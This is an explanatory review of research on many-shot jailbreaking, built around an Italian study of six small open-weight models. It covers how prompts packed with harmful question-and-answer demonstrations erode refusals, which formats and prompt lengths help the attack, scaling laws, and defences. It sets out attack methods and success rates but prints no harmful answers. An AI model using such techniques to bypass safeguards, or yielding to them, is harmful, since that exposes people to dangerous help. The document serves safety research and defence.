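# "Compromesso!": Many-shot jailbreaks in Italian on open-weight language models

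## What is many-shot jailbreaking, and what was known before the Italian study?

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way of getting a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers, then puts the real question at the end. The AI company Anthropic published the technique in April 2024, with results in English. Later that year, *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger, 2024) tested it in Italian on small models that anyone can download.

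A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, so a "7B" model has about seven billion. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which anyone can download and run.

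In pretraining, a language model learns to predict very large amounts of text, some of it harmful. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, which includes safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The training conversations follow a fixed format in which every turn has a label, such as "user" or "assistant". Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that assistant turns usually show the model keeping to its limits, while user turns may contain anything.

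A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more broadly for any malicious text meant to pull a large language model (LLM) away from its developers' intentions. In that sense, a user who gets an English-to-Spanish translation program to answer in Hindi has also jailbroken it. The Italian experiment concerns jailbreaks in the narrower sense.

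### From a few examples to hundreds

Many-shot jailbreaks work through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word without being told to. Each example consists of a question and its answer, and is called a demonstration, or shot.

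In May 2023, Rao and colleagues named a hostile use of this ability "few-shot hacking". They gave a mild example, in which a few sentences with deliberately wrong sentiment labels would lead a model to mislabel the next sentence. In October 2023, Wei, Wang and colleagues used demonstrations against safety training in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They took 20 harmful requests from a public collection of about 500, generated harmful answers to them, and placed between 1 and 20 of these pairs before a new request. They then measured the unsafe response rate, the share of replies that a judge marks as complying with a harmful request.

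Vicuna, a 7B open-weight model, complied 1% of the time with no demonstrations, 8% with one, 45% with five and 87% with ten. Llama 2 7B rose from 0% with no demonstrations to 58% with ten. OpenAI's GPT-4 complied only 1% of the time with five demonstrations, but 46% with ten and 81% with twenty.

The small models could not fit twenty demonstrations, the number GPT-4 was given, into their context windows. A context window is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The 7B models in the experiment had windows of 4,096 tokens, enough for 15 demonstrations, or 10 for Llama 2, which came with a very long set of standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the company's research, a window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. Little more than a year later,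 some held 1,000,000 or more, the length of several novels.

### Hundreds of demonstrations on Claude 2.0

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used longer context windows to scale up the attack. They generated demonstrations with a model that had not been trained to be harmless, shuffled them, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the target question and sent everything as a single prompt. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Some target questions asked for help with harmful acts. Others were yes/no items from personality tests, where the harmful answer expresses a trait such as psychopathy, and the rest were innocent questions that a jailbroken model answers with insults.

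Their headline result is that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. The detailed figures are less even than that. On requests for help with harmful acts, Anil and colleagues report these unsafe response rates, in per cent:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
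| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Eight demonstrations had almost no effect here. With 205, the model still refused a good share of the requests, though the attack's success rates were continuing to rise. Insults were easier to obtain. Their rate passed 50% at around 8 demonstrations and 90% at 256.

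Anil and colleagues compared models from different developers only on the personality questions. Around 128 demonstrations were enough to make GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 give the harmful answer nearly every time. They also varied the format and topics of the prompt, and tried adding warnings to it.

### The power law

Counting harmful replies has a drawback. At low shot counts the rate sits at or near zero, so an attack that is slowly gaining ground looks like one that is getting nowhere. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured negative log-likelihood (NLL), which expresses how improbable a model finds a given text. They took a fixed harmful answer, read off the probability p that the model assigned to it after n demonstrations, and computed −ln p. An answer that the model is certain to give has an NLL of 0, and less probable answers have higher values. The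 average over many questions and many sets of demonstrations followed a simple curve:

expected NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. C sets the height of the curve and equals the NLL at one shot when K is zero. The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls as demonstrations accumulate, so it measures the speed of in-context learning. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the attacker adds demonstrations. When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(NLL) = ln C − α ln n. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope of −α and an intercept that depends on C.

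In an invented example with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the NLL is 4 divided by the square root of n. It is therefore 4 at 1 shot, 1 at 16 shots and 0.5 at 64 shots. Since p = e^(−NLL), the corresponding probabilities are roughly 2%, 37% and 61%.

These are probabilities of one particular answer, which is a suitable measure for a yes/no question. When a reply is several paragraphs long, any exact wording is extremely improbable (the NLLs that Anil and colleagues plot for written-out harmful answers run into the hundreds). For such replies, the measure shows a trend but cannot be converted into an unsafe response rate.

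The same kind of curve appeared when Anil and colleagues gave a model demonstrations from six ordinary question-answering datasets unrelated to safety. They see this as some evidence that the attack relies on general in-context learning. If so, the weakness will be hard to remove without damaging an ability that users value. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that, in two small open-weight models, the internal representation of a fixed harmful request moves steadily out of the region associated with refusal as the number of demonstrations increases from 1 to 16.

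The link with in-context learning would also explain the effect of size. When Anil and colleagues attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones had larger exponents, so they learned faster from the demonstrations and needed fewer of them to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. This does not hold for every task. On ordinary benchmarks of truthfulness and mathematics, results from an older family of models fitted a formula in which every size shares the same exponent and only the floor depends on size. The formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

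### Why fine-tuning delayed the attack

Suppose further training doubles C to 8 in the invented example. The model looks much safer, since the probability of the harmful answer at one shot drops from about 2% to 0.03%. But the NLL still falls to 1 at 64 shots instead of 16, and to 0.5 at 256 shots instead of 64. The attacker needs four times as many demonstrations for the same result, because doubling C multiplies the required number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5. Halving α to 0.25 has a larger effect than doubling C. With C back at 4, reaching an NLL of 0.5 then takes 4,096 shots. If α were zero, no number of demonstrations would help.

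Anil and colleagues measured how fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, affected these two quantities. Ordinary safety training, both supervised (the model imitates good replies) and by reinforcement (good replies earn a reward), raised C but did not lower α, which was the change needed. They then trained on the attack itself, pairing prompts of up to ten shots with harmless replies, and tested the result with up to 30 shots. C rose again and α stayed the same. Anthropic wrote that this kind of mitigation "merely delayed the jailbreak".

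Wei and colleagues had derived a similar result theoretically. If safety training leaves a small share λ of harmful behaviour in the model, then under their assumptions the number of demonstrations sufficient to bring it out grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ, so each tenfold cut in λ raises that number by the same fixed amount.

Anil and colleagues concede that a delay may be enough protection when the context window is short. But they also found that combining the demonstrations with another published jailbreak raised the rate of unsafe responses at every prompt length they tried, so an attacker can undo some of the benefit of fine-tuning.

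In later work, *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's post-training. They treat the model as a learner that begins with a prior probability for each behaviour and revises it with every demonstration. On this reading, post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour without making the behaviour harder to learn from the prompt, which agrees with Anil and colleagues. But in tests on small models trained on synthetic data, the curve based on this approach was better than the power law at predicting results on long prompts from results on short ones. The power law is perhaps best treated as one good description of the data among others.

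Ackerman and Panickssery disagree with Anil and colleagues about the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, mixing ordinary conversations with attacks of up to 49 shots (65 for insults) that each ended in an appropriate reply. On three of their four test sets, the downward slope disappeared and the model gave almost no harmful replies at the longest prompts. On the fourth, some slope remained, and they project that the attack would begin to work again at around 256 shots. They used a different model from Anil and colleagues and trained on much longer attacks, and neither paper shows which difference mattered. Ordinary safety training seems to leave α unchanged, but training on long attacks can probably reduce it.

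### The gap that the Italian study addressed

When Pernisi and colleagues at Bocconi began their study, the evidence for many-shot jailbreaking was in English, as were all the jailbreaks that Rao and colleagues had collected. Others had already tested models with plain harmful prompts in Italian, but Pernisi and colleagues saw a "notable lack of knowledge" about safety outside English.

The evidence also came mostly from large models. Anil and colleagues tested only one small model, Mistral 7B, and only on the personality questions. Wei and colleagues tested 7B models with no more than 15 shots. By the spring of 2024, there were open-weight models of similar size with context windows of 8,192 or 32,768 tokens, which made longer tests possible. The size result gave some reason to expect that small models would resist more shots. But open-weight models are easier to attack, because a person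 running a downloaded model writes the entire prompt and need not install any filter. Consumer services such as ChatGPT, as Anil and colleagues point out, do not let users insert invented assistant turns.

Pernisi and colleagues accordingly asked how effective many-shot jailbreaks are "in a non-English language like Italian, particularly on lightweight, open-weight LLMs".

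## How was the Italian experiment built, and what did it find?

The attack needs harmful questions paired with compliant answers, so Pernisi and colleagues built an Italian dataset of 418 such pairs in seven categories of harm. The questions come from two English test sets.

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer et al., 2023) contains 100 blunt prompts written by hand, half of them questions and half commands. Twenty prompts cover each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Pernisi and colleagues left out the child-abuse prompts, leaving 80.

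The other source was StrongREJECT. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that earlier test sets were full of vague, repetitive or unanswerable requests. In one collection of 520 prompts, for instance, 24 asked for bomb-making instructions. The first version of their replacement has 346 questions about illegal goods, non-violent crime, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence and illicit sexual content. They looked for questions with checkable answers and kept only those that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B refused when asked directly. The two sources together have 426 questions, so nearly all of them went into the Italian dataset.

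This selection shows that two large models refuse the StrongREJECT questions in English. A model with four billion parameters may still answer them in Italian without any jailbreak, so some of its harmful answers in the results may not be caused by the jailbreak.

Pernisi and colleagues generated the answers with an uncensored model, one that follows instructions but has no safety training. They translated the material with DeepL, a machine translation service, and corrected the output by hand. The correction was worthwhile because machine translations of safety prompts often contain errors. In *BeaverTails-IT*, Magazzù, Sormani and colleagues translated 100 English safety prompts into Italian with five open translation models and asked native speakers to mark the errors. All three annotators agreed that 57.2% of the translations had no errors. The meaning was wrong in 11.2% and the grammar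 in 7.4%. Two of the models turned a question about cracking one's knuckles into one about banging or breaking them. DeepL was not among the five, and a careful reader would catch most such errors, so translation errors probably had little effect on the Italian results.

### The models

Pernisi and colleagues tested six models from four families, all of them only a few months old when the study appeared in August 2024.

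| Model | Developer | Released | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | April 2024 | 8,192 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Mistral AI | May 2024 | 32,768 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B and 7B | Alibaba | February 2024 | 32,768 |
| Gemma 2B and 7B | Google | February 2024 | 8,192 |

The smaller windows leave limited room for the attack. For 64 question-and-answer pairs to fit into 8,192 tokens, each pair can average no more than 128 tokens, the length of a short paragraph.

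### How the prompts were put together

Pernisi and colleagues drew 100 samples of 64 pairs each from the 418 pairs. The last pair in each sample was the target. They removed its answer, and the model had to respond to its question. A prompt of k shots contained the last k pairs of the sample, with k ranging from 1 to 64.

A longer prompt therefore adds pairs at the front without changing the target, so each model gets the same 100 target questions at every length. This makes the lengths easier to compare, since easier questions can't make one length look more dangerous than another.

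The samples also mix topics, which probably helps the attack. When Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 only demonstrations about discrimination, the attack failed on requests for help with deception. Demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception.

### What counts as one shot?

Read literally, the procedure gives a k-shot prompt only k − 1 completed demonstrations, because the last k pairs include the target, whose answer has been removed. A four-shot prompt would have three answered questions followed by the target. A one-shot prompt would not be a jailbreak, since it would contain only the target question.

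The study's figure captions support the opposite reading, since they give the number of "demonstrations". So does the work of Anil and colleagues, from which Pernisi and colleagues took their measures and in which n shots means n completed pairs before the target. On this reading, a one-shot prompt has one answered question and then the target.

The choice of reading matters most at one shot, where the average unsafe response rate was 68%. At 32 shots, it hardly matters whether the model saw 31 demonstrations or 32. On the literal reading, one shot means no demonstrations, so the six models complied with about two thirds of plain Italian requests. That rate is a baseline without any attack, and 31 demonstrations raised it by 16 points. On the captions' reading, the models had already seen one demonstration when they reached 68%. The study then has no baseline, and the attack's full effect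 could be much larger than 16 points, because the first demonstration may have caused most of the increase.

The choice also affects any curve fitted to the results, because on the literal reading the first data point would lie at n = 0, where the power law has no finite value.

Results from other studies do not settle whether the one-shot prompt includes a demonstration. Vidgen and colleagues put their 100 prompts to 15 models in English, with no demonstrations and no system prompt (standing instructions to the model). An earlier Mistral 7B gave unsafe replies to 49% of them, and the worst model, Dolly v2 12B, to 69%. An average of 68% would therefore be very high for plain requests, which somewhat supports the captions' reading. But it would also be very high for a single demonstration, since Wei and colleagues got only 8% from Vicuna that way. The paper links to a GitHub repository, and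 checking the code that builds the one-shot prompt would settle the question. Until then, "one shot" is best taken as the study's name for its shortest prompt.

### Measuring the effect

Pernisi and colleagues measured NLL on the answer that they had removed from the target. They calculated it token by token and averaged over the T tokens of the answer:

NLL = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token t | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

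If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. An answer whose tokens all had a probability of 0.25 would have the same average.

Averaging this way makes long and short answers comparable, but it also makes large changes in probability look small. If the NLL of a 100-token answer falls by 0.1 per token, the whole answer becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely.

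The demonstrations and the removed answer come from the same uncensored model and went through the same translation, so each demonstration also shows the tested model the style and typical length of the answer to come. Some of the fall in NLL may reflect this familiarity rather than the model becoming more likely to comply.

The unsafe response rate is a more direct measure. GPT-4 judged whether each reply the models wrote was safe or unsafe, guided by a handful of examples in its instructions. As a check, one author labelled 300 replies by hand. GPT-4 gave the same label in 99% of cases, with a macro F1 score of 97%. The F1 score for a label is high when the judge finds most of the replies that deserve the label and seldom applies it to others. Macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for the two labels, so errors on the rarer label weigh more heavily than they do in the 99% figure.

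About three errors in 300 would barely lower the F1 score of a common label. For the average to be 97%, one label must have been rare, with roughly 15 to 50 replies. Since most replies in the study were unsafe, the rare label was presumably "safe". The evidence that the judge recognises refusals therefore comes from a few dozen cases at most.

The agreement is still high. Vidgen and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge, and it matched the majority label of their three annotators 89% of the time. However, a check against one person's labels can't show how much people disagree. In *Uncovering Unsafety Traits in Italian Language Models*, Rizzi, Magazzù and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to label the replies of three Italian models. They found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.493, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their prompts included contested political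 questions, on which people can be expected to differ. Vidgen and colleagues' three annotators reached 0.83 on the blunt requests of SimpleSafetyTests. Most of the Italian study's questions are closer to these blunt requests, so a second person would probably have changed few of the labels.

A more serious limit is that the label ignores the quality of a reply. Souly and colleagues found that many automatic judges overrate jailbreaks because they give credit to any reply that does not refuse. Their own grader uses this formula:

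score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but gives vague, implausible advice might be rated 0.25 on both of those, for a score of 0.25, whereas a yes/no judge could count it as a complete success. Pernisi and colleagues used the questions from StrongREJECT but a yes/no judge, so their rates measure how often the models complied. The share of replies that would be of real use to someone planning harm is probably lower.

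### What the models did

The average unsafe response rate across the six models rose from 68% at one shot to 84% at 32 shots. Llama 3, Mistral and the Gemma models had high rates from the start, which left little room for an increase. The Qwen models' rates rose more steeply, which Pernisi and colleagues connect with Qwen's multilingual abilities.

The rise was therefore uneven across the six models. Their average gain of 16 points adds up to 96 points, so if the four models with high starting rates had gained 5 points each (an invented figure), the two Qwen models would have gained 38 points each.

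Gemma 2B went against the trend, and its unsafe response rate fell at 32 shots. It is the smallest of the six models and probably could no longer handle so long a prompt. A model that fails in this way may repeat its input or write nonsense, which a judge looking for compliance will tend to mark as safe. Some of the models that Vidgen and colleagues tested responded like this even to a one-sentence request. Jailbreaks can also degrade the output of larger models. Souly and colleagues report that some cut GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 78% to as little as 35%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Gemma 2B had become more cautious.

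The NLL results show the same trend as the response rates. The removed answers became more probable as the prompts grew longer, but each added demonstration had less effect than the one before, as the power law broadly predicts. The confidence intervals are too wide to rank the models reliably from these curves.

### Does the rate escalate rapidly?

According to the abstract, the models' unsafe behaviour "rapidly escalates with more demonstrations". A 16-point rise over the five doublings from 1 shot to 32 is about 3 points per doubling. On Claude 2.0, the rate for discriminatory requests rose by about 28 points per doubling between 32 and 128 shots.

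That comparison is a little unfair, because a rate that starts at 68% can rise by at most 32 points. The share of safe replies fell by half, from 32% to 16%, which is a substantial change, but it took 32 times as many shots. "Rapidly" may be accurate for the Qwen models, but it is too strong for the average. The high starting rate is more striking than the increase.

Chance could also explain some of the movement. Each model gave 100 replies at each prompt length. For a rate p based on n independent replies, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 100 replies, the margin is about 9 points around a rate of 68% and about 7 points around 84%. A single model's rate can therefore shift by several points between two prompt lengths by chance alone.

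The average is more reliable because it rests on 600 replies at each length. If the replies were all independent, the margin of error on each average would be 3 to 4 points, but all six models answered the same 100 questions, so an unusually easy set would raise every model's rate. Even if the 600 replies were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the margin on the difference between the two averages would be about 12 points, less than the observed 16. Using the same questions at both lengths should reduce that margin further. The average rate therefore very probably rose with the number of shots.

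The sample is too small to draw much finer distinctions. The 100 target questions cover seven categories, or about 14 questions per category, so a model's rate for one kind of harm could be off by 20 points or more in either direction.

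## Why do a few demonstrations have such a large effect?

With the shortest prompts in the Italian study, the six models complied with 68% of the harmful requests on average. Claude 2.0 complied with fewer than 1% at up to four shots.

Claude 2.0 was an unusually resistant model. Anil and colleagues also attacked it with requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. A 128-shot prompt succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack that needed no access to a model's parameters. But a small model can resist a few demonstrations too. Ackerman and Panickssery tested Llama 3.1 8B, the successor to one of the six models, in English. It gave inappropriate replies to between 3% and 7% of harmful requests with four demonstrations, and to between 21% and 46% with the longest prompts, which had 28 or 48.

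Small size is therefore not enough to explain the Italian results. Apart from the language itself, the likely causes are the models' safety training, the format of the prompt and the content of the demonstrations.

### Weaker safety training

In the power law, a few demonstrations can be enough to jailbreak a model either because C is low or because α is high. Anil and colleagues found that α grows with model size, so each added demonstration should have less effect on a small model. The high rates at few shots therefore suggest a low C, and ordinary safety training raises C. The average Italian result fits this account because it starts high and then climbs slowly.

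Results from slightly newer models also fit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. They used 50 harmful requests, keeping only those that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o refused when asked directly. None of their six main models complied more than 6% of the time when the prompt began with an ordinary instruction and included up to 128 harmful demonstrations. Two of the six, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are successors to models in the Italian study.

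According to Kim and colleagues, Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to better resist many-shot jailbreaks. Weak safety training in the models of early 2024 is therefore a plausible cause of the high starting rates. The comparison can't prove this, because the two studies also differ in language, questions and prompt format.

### The labels in the prompt

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests from conversations that follow a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Pernisi and colleagues labelled their questions DOMANDA and their answers RISPOSTA, the Italian words for "question" and "answer". They do not say whether they also put the prompt into each model's template, and they list prompt format among the things they did not vary.

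Anil and colleagues varied the format of the prompts that elicit insults. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the starting level of the NLL curve substantially but left its slope about the same. The changes seemed to help the attack, possibly because the prompts no longer resembled the conversations used in safety training.

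The attacker needs fewer demonstrations when the starting level, C, is lower. If α is 0.5, as in the earlier invented example, a format that halves C makes one demonstration as effective as four would otherwise be.

Anil and colleagues also replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and tracked the model's internal representations of those words. Over the first few exchanges, the representations moved towards those of the normal labels as the model learned from the prompt which word marked which speaker.

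Ackerman and Panickssery got the opposite result on Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the real markers with randomly generated ones, inappropriate replies to harmful requests fell to 1% or less, even at the longest prompts. Insults fell less, from about 96% to between 54% and 73%. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model was too small to make sense of the new markers. DOMANDA and RISPOSTA are ordinary words that any model with some Italian has seen used to mark questions and answers, so they are probably closer to Anil and colleagues' "Question" and "Answer" than to random markers.

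Leaving out the chat template could matter more than the choice of labels. Without it, the prompt looks like a document containing a list of questions and answers, and the model may continue the list, as it learned to do in pretraining. The GPT-4 judge is instructed to consider only the first answer after RISPOSTA, which would be useful if the models often went on to write more questions and answers. This is weak evidence that they were continuing the list as a document, because a model can also run on in this way inside a template. A direct test would put the same 100 target questions to each model with and without its template.

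### Does the content have to be harmful?

The topics of the demonstrations probably explain little of the effect when there are only a few demonstrations. In the HarmBench experiment, demonstrations from the same category as the target made the attack stronger, especially when there were few of them. But Pernisi and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random from seven categories, so if the categories were equal in size, a single demonstration would match the target's category only one time in seven.

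Kim and colleagues asked whether the demonstrations need to be harmful at all. They filled prompts with harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless pairs on general topics, or pairs made of meaningless filler text, and ran each test five times with the pairs in different orders. In all these tests they also placed a separate jailbreak instruction before the pairs. Llama 3.1 70B gave these unsafe response rates, in per cent:

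| Pairs in the prompt | Harmful | Harmless | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 83.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 89.5 | 60.5 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| 128 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 512 | 84.8 | 33.1 | 76.0 |

Harmless pairs worked much better than harmful ones up to 32 pairs. At 128 pairs, harmless, harmful and meaningless pairs all had almost no effect. At 512 pairs, when the prompt was about 128,000 tokens long, harmful and meaningless pairs worked better than at any shorter length, while harmless pairs recovered only part of their earlier effect. On Claude 2.0, by contrast, the effect rose steadily with the number of pairs.

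Kim and colleagues separated the effect of prompt length from that of the number of pairs by filling the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long harmful pairs, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Llama 3.1 70B complied 88%, 85% and 80% of the time, respectively. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters more than the number or content of the demonstrations.

That conclusion is too broad for their evidence. The jailbreak instruction was present throughout, so the harmless pairs may only have helped it work. The results also differed between models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 512 harmful pairs produced a rate of 87%, while 512 meaningless pairs produced only 10%.

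Meta's training may also have distorted the comparison. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training and found that harmful pairs worked better than harmless ones. In the finished model, harmless pairs worked better. Perhaps the training made the model more likely to refuse after long runs of harmful answers, which would make harmless pairs look unusually effective.

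The jump near 128,000 tokens cannot explain the Italian results, since none of the six models could process more than 32,768 tokens. The early peak, at one to eight pairs, is closer to what Pernisi and colleagues saw. However, they mention no jailbreak instruction, and Kim and colleagues found no early peak without one.

Harmful content matters more in results from 2026. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), a few-shot attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed in all 50 attempts with harmless examples alone, but succeeded 28% of the time with one harmful example added and 94% with five. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 and Qwen3-VL. The success rate rose with the number of harmful demonstrations and with their share of the prompt, while harmless demonstrations lowered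 it.

Even a recent large model can be jailbroken with a handful of examples if the attack is well suited to it. There seem to be no public results for Italian many-shot prompts on models of this generation.

### What falling NLL cannot show

NLL fell for all six models as the Italian prompts grew longer. Pernisi and colleagues read this as a sign that the models were becoming more likely to give unsafe answers. But the probability of a particular harmful answer has two parts, the probability that the model complies at all and the probability that a compliant reply has exactly this wording:

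p(answer) = p(comply) × p(wording | comply)

Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens T gives the measure used in the study:

NLL = −(1/T) · ln p(comply) − (1/T) · ln p(wording | comply)

If the demonstrations raise the probability of compliance from 1% to 99%, the per-token NLL of a 100-token answer falls by only 0.046. If they instead leave compliance unchanged but make each token of the wording 5% more probable, it falls by 0.049. A near-total loss of refusal and a slight familiarity with the style of the answers therefore lower the NLL by almost the same amount.

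Familiarity is a real possibility in the Italian study, because the same uncensored model wrote the demonstrations and the target answers. Kim and colleagues found that on Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL fell steadily as they added demonstrations, but the unsafe response rate stayed close to zero at most prompt lengths.

The unsafe response rate in the Italian study avoids this problem because it measures compliance directly, but it can't show which feature of the demonstrations made the models comply. For that, the study would have needed a control with harmless Italian pairs. The same uncensored model would write the answers, DeepL would translate them, and the pairs would have the same labels as the harmful ones and similar lengths. Each model would then get the same 100 target questions after no pairs, after harmless pairs and after harmful pairs.

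If harmless pairs raised the unsafe response rate as much as harmful ones, the models would be responding to the format, or to a general pattern in which every question gets an answer. If harmless pairs made no difference, the harmful content would be responsible. The fall in NLL after harmless pairs would also show roughly how much of the fall after harmful pairs comes from Italian and the style of the answers. Any further fall after harmful pairs would be an upper limit on the part due to compliance, since those pairs also make the vocabulary of harmful topics more familiar.

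*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a related design that mixes examples of harmless and harmful compliance in one many-shot prompt to see which kind carries over to a later harmful request. According to the paper, earlier jailbreak research mostly used harmful demonstrations alone.

Without such controls, the best guess is that weak safety training and an unfamiliar prompt format together explain much of the high rate at few shots. This guess is based mainly on newer models of similar size, which barely reacted to a few harmful demonstrations under an ordinary instruction. It is unknown how much the harmful content contributed to the rate in the Italian experiment.

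### Defences

Anil and colleagues tried two defences that alter the prompt before it reaches the model. One puts 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, in front of the attack. The other puts a short warning before the attack and another after it. At 205 shots, the refusals cut the unsafe response rate on Claude 2.0 only from 61% to 54%, while the warnings cut it to 2%.

The main text gives these as results for requests about deception, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the rate without a defence at 205 shots was 73% for deception and averaged 59% across the four categories, which is much closer to 61%.

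The refusals may have failed partly because of their position. Compliant answers outnumbered them ten to one and were closer to the final question. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* instead puts a single refused request at the end of the prompt, and reports that this weakens the attack on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. The average prompt lengths it lists range from about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, whereas Anil and colleagues' longest attacks reached nearly 70,000. One refusal may not be enough against prompts that long.

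A model that reads a warning before every request might also refuse harmless questions. Anil and colleagues left this question for later work.

Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. With the longest prompts, it reduced the rate of inappropriate replies to harmful requests from 21–46% to 1–4%. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it learned a simple number task from examples just as well as the original. In ordinary conversation, though, AI judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied training data would reduce this difference.

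For open-weight models like the six in the Italian study, only the fine-tuning offers much protection, because an attacker running a downloaded copy can leave out any warning or added refusal. The developer's fine-tuning stays in the parameters, although Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that anyone with the parameters can train it away.

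## Does the study show that Italian makes models less safe?

The study does not show that Italian makes models less safe. Pernisi and colleagues ran every test in Italian, so they showed that the attack works in Italian but not whether it works better than in English. Comparing their 68% with the English results for Claude 2.0 does not settle this, because the models, questions and prompt formats also differ.

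An English arm would have put the same questions and demonstrations, in English, to the same six models. It could have shown whether the models comply more often in Italian when there are no demonstrations, and whether demonstrations raise the compliance rate more in Italian. These two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose a model complies with 5% of requests in English and 10% in Italian without demonstrations, and with 60% and 65% when they are added (invented figures). The model is less safe in Italian in both conditions, but demonstrations raise compliance by 55 percentage points in each language.

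### Plain requests in the two languages

Other researchers have supplied part of the missing comparison by testing models with harmful requests in both languages, without demonstrations. The largest test set is M-ALERT, with about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) translated the prompts by machine and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, to judge the replies. Llama 3 8B, one of the six models in the Italian study, gave unsafe replies to 4.5% of the Italian prompts and 2.2% of the English ones. These figures are unweighted averages over 32 categories of harm. Tax fraud alone accounts for a little under half of the gap, with 32% of the Italian replies unsafe and none of the English ones.

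Three smaller test sets cover both languages too. For PolyRefuse, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, ran 572 harmful prompts through Google Translate. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, had models write 1,400 test prompts separately in each of 12 languages. For MultiJail, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 prompts. Each team used a different judge. Some of the unsafe response rates, in per cent:

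| Model | Test set | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | M-ALERT | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | M-ALERT | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PolyRefuse | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RefusEU | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | M-ALERT | 1.1 | 0.8 |
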